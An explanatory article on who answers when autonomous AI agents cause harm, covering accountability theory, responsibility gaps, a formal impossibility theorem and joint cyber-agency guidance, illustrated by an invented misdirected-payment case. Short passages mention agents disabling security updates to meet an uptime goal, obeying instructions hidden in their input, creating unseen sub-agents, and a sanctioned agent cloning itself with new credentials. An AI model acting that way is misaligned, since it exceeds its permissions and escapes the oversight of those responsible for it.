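# Accountability for Autonomous AI Agents

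## What accountability means and who the parties are

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer enquiries, screen job applicants and pay suppliers. When an agent does something harmful, whoever bears the loss will want an explanation and usually a remedy. The software has no money and no position to lose, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the harm. Accountability for AI agents concerns who should answer, to whom, and what can happen to them if their answer is inadequate.

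The worry that computers cannot be held accountable predates AI agents by decades. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a page from a 1979 internal IBM training course, which states that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. According to Jonty Wareing, who tried to trace the page, someone found it among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM's archivists could not locate a copy. Businesses now let software make management decisions, so the problem has become a practical one.

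### What an AI agent is

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), most definitions describe a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with the NSA, CISA and three other national cyber security agencies. It treats accountability as one of five categories of risk, and similarly distinguishes agents from earlier language-model systems by their ability to pursue an underspecified objective and make long-term plans for reaching it.

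A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent connects the same kind of model to an email account, a database or a payment system, so the model's output becomes an action. Ordinary software also acts unsupervised, as when a bank's standing order pays the rent every month, but it follows a path that a programmer fixed in advance. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a probabilistic model generates an agent's plan as it goes, which makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict. Someone who tells an agent to pay this week's invoices specifies an outcome, and the agent works out which records to consult and what to do if two of them disagree.

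People still set the limits within which an agent acts. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, how far it can decide how to reach the goal. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. An agent that can only read files may be free to choose its method but do little damage, while a payment agent that follows a detailed procedure has almost no such freedom and can still empty an account. Human involvement ranges from approving every action to merely observing, perhaps with an audit afterwards. In between, the agent stops for consent at certain steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

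The word "autonomous" can confuse discussions of who is accountable. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) note that computer scientists use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, whereas moral philosophers after Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, which is the basis of moral responsibility. They argue that no current AI system has this second capacity, and that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous behaviour" distracts from the people who designed its training, defined its permissions and authorised its use. This is a good reply to a company that wants to blame its software, but it does not establish which of those people should answer for the failure, and Medsker and Virmani themselves hold that no individual fully controls what such a system does.

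### Accountability, and what it is not

Scholars use "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review whose author counted 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. Writers on AI often start from a narrower definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum can question the actor further and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

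Suppose a human bookkeeper pays the wrong account. She is the actor, and her manager is the forum. The manager asks what happened, she replies that the file was out of date, and the manager asks why she didn't call the supplier to check. The manager then decides whether her reason was good enough, and she may get a warning or lose her job. This example contains every part of the definition: who answers, to whom, for what, by what process and with what consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, also explicitly requires standards for the forum to judge the conduct against. Without them, the manager could not tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

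Bovens allows for many kinds of forum, including courts, auditors, parliaments, professional bodies and journalists. The consequences range from fines and damages to a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and leave parliament to apply pressure. But he insists that the account be obligatory, so an organisation that voluntarily publishes a report for no particular audience has not given an account in his sense.

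Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Kun (2025), who applies the actor-and-forum account to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. The disagreement matters for agents because software might learn to give decent explanations long before anyone finds a way to penalize it for bad ones.

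Three neighbouring terms need separating from accountability.

*Responsibility* can mean having to see to a future task or outcome, or being the one who may be blamed for a past one. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in which someone is responsible but not accountable. If a bus passenger leaves a seat empty, and two strangers meet as a result and later marry, the passenger is in some sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call the passenger to account for it. Managers separate the two terms differently. In a RACI chart, a common tool for assigning work (the letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed), several people can be responsible for carrying out an activity, but only one is accountable for it.

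*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It differs from accountability, since a company can meet its liability by settling a claim without explaining anything to anyone, and a minister can resign over a failure for which no court would award damages.

*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct which instruction, component or decision led to an action. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of a set of intergovernmental AI principles, says that those who build and run AI systems should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries. But even a complete log does not determine who must respond. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) draws the same contrast between accountability, which requires someone to come forward and explain how a system works and why, and transparency, which lets people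 see for themselves how it works.

### Why the agent cannot be the one who answers

An agent asked why it paid an invoice will generate reasons that look like an account. However, IMDA warns that the reasoning text a model writes is not analogous to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did. A bookkeeper may also give her manager a false explanation, but she knows she will face consequences if the manager finds out.

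Obligation is a harder obstacle, because legal duties fall on legal persons, those who can hold rights and duties in law. A legal person need not be human, since companies qualify, but Blycha and colleagues observe that identifiable people stand behind every company and can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf. They write that no legal system has yet extended personhood to an AI system. They are promoting a registration scheme that ties agents to legal persons, though this point does not depend on it. Some American legislators want to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Idaho passed the first such statute in 2022, ruling out personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids the state's government bodies to grant or recognise AI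 personhood. The 2026 forum post *can ai be conscious in ohio* counts four states that have passed similar bills and argues that they acted too early.

An agent is hard to punish because it has no savings, career or liberty to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owner of a failed business opens a new one to escape its debts. Punishing one agent also wouldn't teach the next one anything, because each new agent starts from scratch, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out. An operator can switch off a faulty agent, and often should. This removes the immediate danger, at least until someone starts the same model with the same instructions, but it doesn't compensate anyone the agent has harmed.

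Some scholars would change this. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask what would happen if the law penalized only the employer when a shop employee committed murder. Employers cannot watch every employee every minute, and people who use agents cannot review every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of having one. They argue that the law therefore needs a way to act on the agent directly. They propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, so an AI system in control of it would have something to lose. *A Pragmatic View* suggests a more modest change, requiring an agent to carry registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. This is modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner set aside for a slave to trade with and that capped the owner's liability.

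Both proposals answer the objection that an agent has no assets by having people put assets behind it. However, a cap on the owner's liability leaves the victim to bear any loss above the cap. No legislature has adopted either proposal. An older worry comes from the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues report this worry but reject it.

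Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in giving accounts. In their fictional earthquake scenario, a human operator asks a supply robot why it arrived late, traces the delay to a rule about out-of-date maps, and changes the rule for every robot. Here accountability improves the system. But when the operator's own orders later ground several drones, a human supervisor starts the inquiry, and the operator's decision is scrutinised. For now, the actor who must give an account in Bovens's relationship is a person or company, and IMDA assigns that role to the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them.

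### The parties

Several companies are usually involved in building and running one agent. The *developer* trains the AI model inside it. The *vendor* builds the agent around that model and sells it. A *tool provider* supplies a service that the agent calls, such as a database or a payment connection. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts the agent into use; the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the word "operator" for much the same role. One company can fill more than one role. For example, a bank that builds its own agent is both vendor and deployer.

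The *named owner* is the person within the deployer who is recorded as answerable for a given agent. IMDA describes an example at PwC Singapore, where a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports has a "use case owner". The owner remains accountable for responsible use of the system and for adequate human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agents, and staff check each draft before relying on it. The *user* gives the agent its goal or works with its output.

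The last party is the *outsider* who is harmed. Outsiders may have no contract with any of the companies and no access to their records. In Bovens's terms, they often have the least power to demand an account despite having the strongest interest in one, and they may need a court or a regulator to ask the questions.

### An invented case: the $48,000 invoice

A hypothetical company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. An employee in the finance department sets the goal of paying the invoices due that week. A planning agent divides the work into steps. A retrieval agent looks up a supplier's bank details in the supplier database, which still lists an account the supplier has stopped using, and a payment agent prepares the transfer. The system requires a person's approval before any money is sent, and a clerk approves the payment, one of 200 requests that day. The payment agent sends $48,000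 to the outdated account, and the supplier goes unpaid.

The model, the agent product and the supplier database come from three different companies. Even if the clerk spent an entire eight-hour day on the requests, that left less than two and a half minutes for each.

| Candidate | What they controlled | What they might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model deals with old or conflicting records | We did not choose the task or the data |
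| Vendor | How the three agents pass work along, and what the approval screen displays | The customer chose the settings and the database |
| Tool provider | The database | Keeping the entries current was the customer's job |
| Deployer | The decision to let agents make payments, their permissions, the clerk's workload | We bought reputable products and kept a human check |
| Named owner, if the deployer recorded one | Approval of this use of the agents | I had no say over the database or the staffing |
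| User | The goal | I asked for invoices to be paid, not for this transfer |
| Clerk | The last chance to stop the payment | Nothing on the screen looked wrong, and I had 200 of them |

Even the supplier might belong on the list, if it never told anyone about its new account.

This difficulty arose in large organisations long before AI, and Bovens discusses it as the problem of many hands. He describes four ways in which a forum can respond, each of which would hold a different party accountable in the invoice case. The forum can hold the deployer to account as a single body, so that the supplier doesn't have to work out who did what inside the deployer. It can start with the most senior manager and work down the chain of command. It can hold any member of the finance department answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution.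 Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but it requires the most evidence, which in this case is spread across the deployer and three other companies. Some philosophers would add that perhaps none of these people or organisations meets the usual conditions for blame, a possibility known as a responsibility gap.

Each party's accountability would depend largely on details that the invented case leaves open, such as whether the screen showed the clerk the date of the bank record, whether the tool provider's contract promised regular checks, and whether anyone at the deployer had ever asked how many payments one person can properly review in a day.

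## Philosophical and formal arguments about responsibility gaps

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people bear moral responsibility when they deserve praise or blame for the effects of what they chose to do. Philosophers disagree about whether AI creates responsibility gaps, in which someone seems to owe an answer for a harm but nobody deserves the blame. The disagreement matters in practice because better records can help identify who is to blame only if someone is.

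### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. Andreas Matthias worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, and he was writing about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
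2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The manual sets out how the machine behaves, so the operator can predict and control it. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility moves to the manufacturer.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control each thing it does.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody had enough knowledge and control, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

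A man who burns down his house with a candle is normally responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles burn, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias's example of a learning machine is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can argue that the system has altered its own program since installation. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow it some errors.

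Having an expert check every decision would restore control, but it would often defeat the purpose of automation. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas, where people want it because no expert is available. He also accepts that harm without fault is not new. Nobody blames the technician if a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and society absorbs the loss. He expects such cases to become more common because he thinks people will not give up learning machines.

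Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, concluding that it would be wrong to send them to war because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they caused.

Today's agents fit the argument less well than the elevator does. Many of them run on a model whose weights the developer fixed before release, so the agent doesn't change its own program while the customer uses it. Other parts of the argument apply better. Matthias observed that nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it has learned, so testers can only infer this from its behaviour. He also observed that a software agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault too late to intervene. For these reasons, a particular action is hard to predict even if the model never changes.

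### Many hands

Attempts to assign blame can also fail because too many people contributed to the harm. Some of them acted badly, but each contributed too little to deserve blame for the whole harm, or nobody can separate one contribution from another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996.

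*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a partly automated car. A driver operates it, one company builds it, a second supplies its digital systems and a third supplies the machine learning, which draws on data from many other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. Any of them might contribute to a crash that none could have predicted or prevented alone.

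Many hands and Matthias's gap can look the same to a victim, who gets no satisfactory answer in either case. An investigator who could see everything that happened would be able to distinguish them. In the invented invoice case, she might find that the tool provider had stopped checking its bank records, that the vendor had left the record's date off the approval screen, and that the deployer had given one clerk 200 requests in a day. This would be a problem of many hands, because she could criticise several people even though no lapse alone would have sent $48,000 to the wrong account.

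In a variant of the invented case, the database is up to date, the clerk has plenty of time, and the screen shows the correct account. After the clerk approves the payment, the payment agent enters a different account number, which it never did in extensive testing, and nobody can work out why. The investigator may find no lapse, which is the situation that worried Matthias. More evidence would help in the original case, but here somebody has to decide who will bear the loss even though no one is at fault.

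### Four gaps in the invoice case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, which have different causes and need different remedies.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias had in mind. A person is culpable if she has no good excuse and did wrong either intentionally or with enough knowledge and control to have avoided it. In the invoice case, everyone has at least a partial excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on having an excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation.

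The *moral accountability gap* concerns the ordinary expectation that people can explain their actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell her patient what the diagnosis is based on. If the unpaid supplier calls the finance department, the employee may also be unable to explain why the agents chose the old account. The gap arises partly because the technology is opaque and partly because vendors keep the workings of their products secret to protect them from competitors and to keep customers dependent on their support.

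The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe an explanation to a forum such as a parliament or an auditor. The company in the invoice case is private, so this gap would arise only if the payer were a public body such as a city council. The council's auditor might then discover that a private vendor had made the important choices and had no duty to explain them to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors that could not or would not explain the failures of welfare systems they had built for American states. Automation also moves discretion from officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

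The *active responsibility gap* arises before anything goes wrong. People who design or use a system may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may know this but lack the means or motivation to do it. The vendor's engineers might have assumed that customers would check their own bank records. The clerk presumably knew that the job was to catch errors, but had little chance of doing it well with 200 requests to get through.

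The four gaps interfere with accountability at different stages. If nobody can explain what the agents did, the process stops at the first stage. If the only gap is in culpability, a company could give a full and honest account and the forum would still find nobody who deserved punishment.

### Blame that lands on the wrong person

Organisations can make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation and the companies behind it.

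The clerk in the invoice case could easily become one, because the approval record carries the clerk's name and a manager can truthfully say that a human authorised the payment. An approval checkpoint can therefore give a company someone to blame even when that person lacked the time or information to stop a mistake. Blaming the clerk would also hide the active responsibility gap, since the company would have less reason to examine the workload or the screen.

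Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's concern that responsibility gaps may encourage scapegoating, because people who cannot find a fitting target for their anger will look for someone else to blame. Researchers have begun to study in experiments whom people actually blame.

### Replies to the argument

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies by whether the writer doubts that the gaps exist, accepts them without much concern, or accepts them and worries. Someone can consistently take different positions on different gaps, so it helps to ask which gap each reply would close.

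Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies and blame is only one part of it. Even if nobody foresaw the error, the supplier can demand an explanation and its money, and the deployer can correct the agents. Tigard's argument does most to close the two accountability gaps, provided that somebody has the information to give an explanation. It does less to close the culpability gap, because the fact that people can extend blame to a new case doesn't show that the blame would be fair. It also does nothing by itself to make an engineer more careful beforehand.

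Another reply is that choosing to deploy an unpredictable system is itself blameworthy. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we blame him for deciding to drive. Similarly, a manager who lets agents make payments from a database that nobody checks can be blamed without knowing which payment will go wrong. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers. He distinguishes this from responsibility for what the elevator does on a given day.

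The disagreement is about what a person has to foresee to be responsible. Matthias considers a manufacturer that knows, for example, that 97% of its elevators will perform within 1% of their optimum. He argues that this knowledge does not help assign responsibility because it does not guarantee against errors. This seems too quick, since people regularly blame others for running a risk, and a statistic is often the best description of that risk. Lawmakers can also refuse to accept unpredictability as an excuse, and some statutes already bar the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

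This reply closes the culpability gap when someone with authority ran an unreasonable risk, but not when the deployer took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept the gap that remains. In their 2016 argument, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report it, bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society tolerates this if builders have reduced the risk, both overall and to each person, as far as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about the equivalent standard for AI. Their objection is fair for new uses of agents, but parts of the invoice case need no new standard, because businesses knew well before they had AI agents that they should verify bank details and give the people who approve payments time to read them.

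Even when someone is justifiably blamed for a harm, the victim can be left without an explanation. Khomkhunsorn (2025) concludes in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that there is no culpability gap, but gaps in accountability and active responsibility remain.

A person might also choose to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed an early version of this idea, in which a military commander agrees in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. But blame implies fault, and a commander who was careful is not at fault just because she agreed to accept blame. If she was careless, she deserves blame even without the agreement.

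Kiener (2025) defends a version that concerns answerability instead of blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We don't blame him, but we would think badly of him if he drove on without a word. Kiener argues for strict moral answerability, meaning that a person can owe others an answer without having been at fault. Someone can also take on this duty by declaring it, much as a promise creates a new obligation. A manager at the deployer could tell the supplier that she will answer for the misdirected payment. She would then owe it an explanation, probably an apology, and some effort to prevent a repeat. A stranger could not do the same, because he could neither explain what happened nor put it right.

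This can close the moral accountability gap, and also the public one if the duty is attached to an office. It leaves the culpability gap open by design. But people may decline to volunteer, which is a reason to make answerability a condition of certain jobs. A company does something like this when it records a named owner for an agent. If the duty leads the owner to ask about databases and workloads before deployment, it also narrows the active responsibility gap. However, an owner who cannot find out what the agent did can offer little more than an apology, and one whom the company punishes for every failure has become a moral crumple zone.

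### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that some combinations of people and AI agents defeat any attempt to assign responsibility. They imagine dividing responsibility for each type of outcome among the members of a group, as a set of shares. The AI agents count as members and can receive shares. The division must follow four rules:

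- **Attributability:** a member receives a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given what it knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor acts on a program's advice, and the doctor's notes then influence the program's next recommendation. The mutual adjustments around the loop must settle into a single stable pattern. Each AI agent's behavior must also be a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and a policy of its own that uses private information.

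Tibebu and Shemtaga score each agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. The other is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains for someone who knows the supervisor's beliefs. A diagnostic program with values of 0.30 and 0.85 scores 0.255. Let *L* be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops, and let *k* be the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. The theorem states that no division can satisfy all four rules if

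*L* > 1 − 1/*k*.

The right-hand side, called the Accountability Horizon, is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes result only from the interaction within the loop, so the attributability rule excludes everyone outside it. To predict such an outcome, each member has to predict an AI agent whose reasoning it can see only in part. By the proof's main lemma, this limits each member's foresight to 1 − *L*. The foreseeability rule then allows the *k* members together to hold at most *k*(1 − *L*) of the responsibility, but completeness requires them to hold all of it. With three members and *L* = 0.7, they can hold at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. This contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity rule.

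Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three hypothetical systems, and then make the trading agents more autonomous to push that system over the line.

| Hypothetical system | Members of smallest loop | *L* | Horizon | Most responsibility the loop can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 |
| Financial trading | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
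| Government drafting and review | No loop | Not needed | None | Theorem does not apply |

They also generated thousands of random groups by computer, and the results matched the formula. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems. In one experiment where they made most agents highly autonomous, only 6.9% of the groups crossed the horizon when the minimum share was 0.01, rising to 27.2% when it was 0.5.

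Real deployments probably contain the necessary loops. On Tibebu and Shemtaga's definition, one member influences another if its output affects what the other does. The payment agent's request affects the clerk, and the clerk's approval affects the payment agent, so the approval checkpoint arguably forms a loop of two. The autonomy condition is much harder to meet. The score is the product of two fractions, one of which is the share of the agent's actions that its supervisor would not approve. That share must exceed half for the score to pass 0.5, the threshold for a loop of two, and must exceed two-thirds in a loop of three. A company would soon switch off a payment agent that behaved like this. Some agents that trade at high speed or explore unusual strategies might qualify, but Tibebu and Shemtaga have no measurements from working systems and say that collecting them would be the most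 useful next step.

The proof also has weaknesses that would matter even for a highly autonomous agent. It excludes everyone outside the loop on the grounds that changing an outsider's action does not change the loop members' equations. But an outsider's action can be an input to those equations. If the deployer had given the payment agent narrower permissions, the agent would have acted differently, and the probability of a wrong payment would have changed. The deployer therefore qualifies for a share of responsibility under the attributability rule, and the sum over loop members omits someone who could be responsible.

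Oddly, the foreseeability rule would limit a driver who runs a red light, with a 1% chance of hitting someone, to 1% of the responsibility for the collision. Rare accidents would therefore break the rules even in groups with no AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below the horizon only by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1. The lemma has the opposite problem with common outcomes, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's reasoning can still predict an error that occurs nine times out of ten. An intermediate step in their appendix includes this base rate, but the final limit of 1 − *L* omits it.

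Letting software hold shares of responsibility makes the theorem more lenient than most people would want. The hospital loop contains one physician and two AI programs. By the lemma, the physician can hold at most 0.825 of the responsibility, so the programs must hold the rest, although they cannot answer for it in any ordinary sense. If only people could hold shares, by the same reasoning a loop with one person would fail at any level of autonomy above zero.

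Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot restore accountability while autonomy stays fixed above the horizon. They accept that transparency can restore it, but in their model it does so by making an agent's beliefs easier to predict, which lowers the agent's autonomy score. A company could therefore cross back below the horizon by making its agents' reasoning transparent and changing nothing else.

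The theorem still supports a more modest claim, that responsibility for the whole of a harm cannot always be divided among individuals if each person's share depends on that person's foresight. But rules need not require individual shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if the rules require only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They also cite joint and several liability, which lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for the entire harm. Bovens's suggestion that a forum treat an organisation as a single body avoids the impossibility in the same way.

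### Promise Theory and the end of the chain

Tibebu and Shemtaga count any unassigned responsibility as a failure. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026), Mark Burgess doubts that a chain of responsibility must have a unique end. He reasons from Promise Theory, a way of describing cooperation between independent actors, which can be people, software or anything else that makes its own choices. He first used the theory to model CFEngine, a program for configuring computers. A promise is any signal of what an actor intends to do, and the basic principle is that an actor can make promises only about itself.

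Burgess's Downstream Principle holds that the receiver decides what to do with whatever it receives. For example, a catcher can let a thrown ball drop. Responsibility for each choice lies with whoever could have refused. In an AI agent, the language model proposes an action, and the software around the model determines whether it is carried out. If a tool then returns false information, the same software is responsible for rejecting it.

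In the invoice case, the retrieval agent accepted an old record from the database, the payment agent accepted the account number, and the clerk accepted the payment request. Burgess gives an agent's owner the "ultimate responsibility" for it, which points to the deployer. But he also gives the end user the "final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services, which points to the employee who set the goal. He expects an inquiry will seldom find a single culprit. More often, he expects, several parties will judge the same events by their own criteria, and a court will have to reach a reasonable compromise.

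This is closer than the theorem to how people settle disputes, and it allows the deployer to be held responsible, which the theorem does not. However, Burgess offers no cases or data to show that courts should reason this way, and a person with the formal power to refuse may be unable to use it in practice. The clerk was the last person who could have stopped the payment, so a careless reading of the Downstream Principle would turn the clerk into a moral crumple zone. Burgess says that evidence of negligent policies could shift the balance of blame, and assigning one person 200 approvals a day looks like such a policy. He is more generous to vendors, arguing that a user who accepts the terms and conditions takes on responsibility for safe use unless the product has serious bugs. Whether a contract can shift that much responsibility is partly a legal question.

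Burgess also suggests that society might come to treat an advanced agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and eventually as a responsible individual. The chain of responsibility could then end with the agent itself, but an agent with nothing to lose would be poorly suited to that position.

He suggests, more practically, that people can still locate a failure if they make sufficiently detailed promises in advance. In the invoice case, the tool provider might have promised to verify bank details every month, the vendor to display the date of the last check, and the deployer to limit how many payments one clerk reviews. An investigator could then check who broke their promise, and if all three had, the supplier could pursue all of them.

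## What the joint NSA and CISA guidance says about accountability

To find out which party broke a promise, an investigator needs a record of what the agents did. Most of the advice on accountability in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is about creating and protecting that record. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the document with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the release on 1 May 2026, although NSA (2026) dated its press release 30 April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a separate web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in July.

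The agencies wrote the guidance for government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and private industry. Nobody has to follow it, though NSA encourages organisations to do so. In a closing disclaimer, the agencies warn readers not to treat it as legal advice and refuse liability for any loss from relying on it. Companies may still feel some pressure to comply. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell, tells organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to build "defensible records" of how they reduce risk.

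The agencies' strictest advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could cut back or drop a repetitive process before handing it to an agent. On a plain reading, the company in the invented invoice case should not have let agents send $48,000 at all. But the agencies later explain how to expand an agent's autonomy in stages and how to approve high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than the introduction allows.

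### The other four risks

Accountability is the last of the agencies' five risk categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, as when a calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings. Anyone who takes control of the agent gains that access. Design and configuration risks come from insecure setup. For example, if software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can keep using a permission that should have expired.

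Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because installing them requires a reboot. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. If one agent invents an answer and others accept it as true, a small error can spread through the whole system.

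### The accountability section

The section on accountability is just over a page long. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that the architecture of an agent system can obscure what caused an action, and that this matters more as people give agents more roles and capabilities. They discuss the problem under three headings.

Under "actions and processes", the guidance first discusses the opacity of agents' decisions, which makes the systems hard to understand, monitor and audit. An agent can also start secondary tasks, create sub-agents and extend the delegation chain in ways the operator cannot always see. If the planning agent in the invoice case had created a helper to compare two bank records, the finance department might never have known the helper existed.

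Agents may also act differently when they receive identical prompts. A model's output is partly random, its context window (the text available to it at that moment) may differ, and the database or website it consults may have changed. Engineers can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by running the program again with the same input. An agent might make the payment correctly the second time, but that would not show that it had worked properly the first time. Engineers could estimate how often the error occurs by running the agent many times, but they might still not learn why it occurred on the day in question.

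Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make logs very big, and much of their content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. A company could therefore record everything and still struggle to find the few lines that explain a payment.

The agencies illustrate this with a scenario in which several agents work together on a task, such as approving payments or updating records, and produce a wrong result. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each made part of the decision, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The logs are fragmented, the agents' reasoning is opaque, and their interactions had unintended effects. The organisation has trouble explaining the outcome, assigning responsibility or showing that it met its obligations.

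The invoice case uses the same three kinds of agent as the agencies' scenario, which has no people in it, but adds a clerk, three outside companies and an unpaid supplier. The agencies' scenario is the only one of their five without an attacker, a malicious insider or a possibly malicious tool, so they clearly see accountability as a problem for ordinary mistakes as well as for attacks. They describe the difficulty, but not what a well-prepared organisation could have found out.

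Under "accuracy", the agencies explain why language models make mistakes. Developers typically train a model to produce output that resembles material people have rated highly, which does not teach it to recognise when a question is beyond its knowledge. The model may then invent a plausible answer, known as a hallucination. Connecting it to tools and documents doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may still draw on what it learned in training, and often nothing in the output reveals this.

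The agencies don't explain why they list accuracy under accountability, when it seems at first to belong under behaviour risks. A manager can hold a bookkeeper accountable however many mistakes she makes, and an agent that made no mistakes could still leave useless records. But the agencies' point about undisclosed sources offers a good reason. Suppose the payment agent used a wrong account number. The bank statement wouldn't show where the number came from, and an investigator would need to know that to decide whom to question. If it came from the supplier database, she should question the tool provider and whoever chose the database. If the model invented it, she should question the developer, and also the vendor, which could have used ordinary software to check the number against the database.

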